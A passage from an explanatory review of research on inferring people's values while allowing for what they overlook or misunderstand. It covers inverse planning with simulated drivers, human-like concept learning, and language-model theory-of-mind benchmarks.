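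Banerjee and colleagues used this network to simulate 215 drivers, who differed in how much their attention depended on other vehicles' movements. Each driver made 80 trips, eight in each scene, or about 12 minutes of driving in total. The program needed at least this much driving to reach an answer, and it recovered the drivers' habits reliably.

### Why inferring only rewards failed

Inverse reinforcement learning gave a poor imitation of the driver who tends to ignore ice, even though Banerjee and colleagues let it fit more than a reward for driving on ice. It could also add a separate reward for driving on ice between traffic cones, and adjust how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about later rewards.

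The failure probably occurs because a driver who likes ice behaves differently from one who treats it as ordinary road. In the grid world, a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. If one patch of ice has a cone on each side and another has a parked car on each side, crossing the first loses the driver 4 points on average, and crossing the second loses at least 40. A driver who isn't thinking about ice will be equally willing to cross either patch. A driver who knows about the ice, and gets a bonus of 10 points for driving on it, will cross the first and avoid the second. A bonus large enough to make the second worth crossing would also make the first worth a long detour.

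No single bonus for ice reproduces the behaviour of someone who has overlooked the ice. The program can partly hide the mismatch by modelling the driver as more random, but a random driver sometimes misses the destination, as the imitation did.

A separate bonus for every patch would probably have fitted these trips, but it would be useless for predicting the driver's behaviour on another road. Banerjee and colleagues also looked for a scene in which reward-only inference would fail this way, so their result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

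The method's task was easier than it would be with real people. The program was given the drivers' rewards, and it interpreted the trips with the same model that had generated them. The drivers whose habits it estimated were all simulated, although the surrounding traffic followed recorded human driving. Each simulated driver also kept one construal for a whole trip, whereas a real driver changes hers when she looks over her shoulder halfway through a merge. The researchers call testing the method on human behaviour an important next step.

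The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) does interpret its partner's actions from the partner's point of view. The robot and a human build a structure that they see from different viewpoints, and the robot has to infer what the human wants the structure to look like. For each possible goal, a language model predicts what the human would do given their view of it, and the robot compares these predictions with the human's actual moves and messages. The robot can use the human's position to work out what they can see, but this would not reveal what they had failed to notice.

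### Explaining away real preferences

If a system can attribute any choice to misunderstanding, it can keep its existing estimate of what a person values, whatever that person does. A family may leave financial support unclaimed out of pride, or because it doesn't want to hand over its bank records. A system that attributes the choice to ignorance may enrol the family anyway. With the numbers used earlier, 31 of every 100 families it enrolled would not have wanted the support.

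This is a good objection to enrolling people without asking, but a weaker one to the inference itself. The system could send a letter instead, which would help the families that want the support and barely inconvenience the others. The letter would also produce better evidence of what each family wants. Suppose 90% of families read it, and 90% of those who read it and want the support apply. If a family still does not apply, the probability that it wants the support falls from 69% to 29%, and the system should leave it alone. If the system instead concluded that the family must have misunderstood the letter, a failure to apply could never count against its belief that the family wants the support.

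The starting assumptions can also serve the interests of whoever chooses them. Rane and colleagues say that a recommender system should not infer a taste for expensive things when a shopper buys an expensive item without realising that a cheaper alternative is available. A shop that makes more money from expensive items has a reason to make that inference. A campaign to change what people buy has a reason to call every purchase it dislikes a misunderstanding. Behaviour alone will often fit either explanation, a real preference or a misunderstanding, so someone other than the designer should examine the assumptions.

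Ignoring misunderstandings altogether is not a neutral alternative. A system that did so to respect Alice's choices would send her vouchers for the franchise.

### Giving a system human-like concepts

Attention-aware inverse planning chooses among things that the designers have already described to the system, so it can't help if the system lacks one of the person's concepts. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, instead give the system human-like concepts before it learns anyone's values. They represent concepts by how similar different actions seem. In their example, a robot steals some candy and its owner penalises it. If the robot groups actions as its owner does, it will avoid other actions that the owner considers harmful without trying them first.

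In the simplest version of their theory, the robot knows the owner's scores for two actions, y₁ and y₂, and predicts the score for a new one:

predicted score = g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Here g is how similar the new action seems to each of the old ones, and p is how similar the old ones seem to each other. Suppose the known scores are −2 and −3, and the owner's similarities are g = 0.6 and p = 0.5. A robot that shares them will predict a score of −2. If it uses g = 0.2 instead, it will predict about −0.7 and may treat the action as nearly harmless. If it gets g right but uses p = 0.1, it will predict about −2.7. Both mistakes are the same size, but the one about the new action causes a larger error in the prediction. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for larger numbers of actions.

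The tests used programs that repeatedly chose one action from a small selection and received a score for it. In the first simulations, the similarities between actions came directly from the moral scores that the program had to learn, so a program with the right similarities already had much of the information it was meant to learn. Later experiments are better evidence, because they compared language models' similarity judgments with people's and covered ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Models with more human-like judgments learned the values faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning.

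Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient, and Alice's case shows why. A system with a human concept of a door may still fail to infer that she thinks this one is locked. People's concepts also vary, so a system that has learned the average person's concepts may misjudge the values of someone whose concepts are unusual. Human-like concepts give a system a better list of possible construals, but it still has to infer which one a particular person is using.

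### Whether language models make the allowance

Language models learn from human writing, so they have many human concepts available without anyone having to list them. The tasks that Liu and colleagues used don't show whether models use these concepts to allow for what a person doesn't know, because the people in the tasks knew all their options.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) ran a closer test in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want. The paper adapts the food truck scenes into a written task with three restaurants. An agent leaves an open Chinese restaurant to check on a Japanese one that it can't see from there. It finds the Japanese restaurant closed and goes back to the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The agent therefore probably likes Japanese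 food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

GPT-4o had to divide its confidence among 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, so an even split would have given each 5%. It gave the correct hypothesis 1.2%, or 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. With two more elaborate prompting methods, the figures were 3.7% and 0.3%, and the model became more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, which is what it ended up eating.

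Gelpí and colleagues then combined the model with inverse planning. For each hypothesis, GPT-4o estimated what an agent with those tastes would do, given what it could see from its current room. The program used these estimates to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The right hypothesis now got 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent walked away from it, the same hypothesis got only 0.3%, so the method does not infer a hidden preference from every detour. GPT-4o could apparently supply the information the inference required, but did not combine it without help.

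The method also did better with a simulated office worker who liked Thai and Indian food but ate something else at three of four meals because she was ill or had little choice. GPT-4o alone put 62% of the probability on hypotheses that she liked plain or comfort food, and 5% on the two that matched her real tastes. With inverse planning, those two got 37%.

The results were less encouraging when the agent had a false belief. Gelpí and colleagues used an existing set of questions about the goals of someone searching for things in a flat. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would get about half right.

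| Percentage of goals identified | Searcher's belief is true | Searcher's belief is false | Searcher has updated the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 with inverse planning | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 |

Inverse planning helped a lot when the searcher was right or had updated a belief, but hardly at all when the searcher was wrong. The case where the searcher was wrong is the most like Alice's, and the combined system was still 30 points behind people.

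GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Newer tests mostly measure related abilities. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models often pass tests based on short stories about false beliefs but score below people on harder tests. Scores rose substantially when a separate program kept track of events in the story, so some of the models' mistakes may come from losing track of who moved what rather than from failing to understand that someone can be wrong.

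*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on what they know about others. Agents in a simulated house each had private information and could exchange only a few messages. On the hard set of tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, though they averaged 45% on direct questions about what their partners knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report a partner's knowledge but can't reliably use it. However, 90% of the examples they used to generate the hard set were tasks that GPT-5.4 or similar models had already failed. On the standard set, Google's Gemini-Pro did better on the tasks than on the questions, completing 39.2% of its attempts and answering 27.5% of the questions correctly. The tasks also tested cooperation and didn't require models to infer anyone's values.

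The skill also includes recognising when the evidence is inconclusive. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open-source model on questions about people's preferences, including some that can't be answered from the information given. The questions use incomplete lists of preferences rather than records of behaviour, but a model that guesses a missing ranking would probably also guess when interpreting Alice's weekday walks.

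A direct test for current models could use three versions of Alice's story. In the first, the model is given only the facts that she walks to the franchise on weekdays and that the building by the courtyard looks locked. It should answer that these facts reveal little about which coffee she prefers. The second version adds her Saturday visits to the bakery's stall, and the model should now favour the bakery. In the third, there is no stall, and Alice cuts through the building every morning to post her letters before walking to the franchise. Since she knows the way to the bakery, the model should infer that she prefers the franchise, not that she misunderstands the route.
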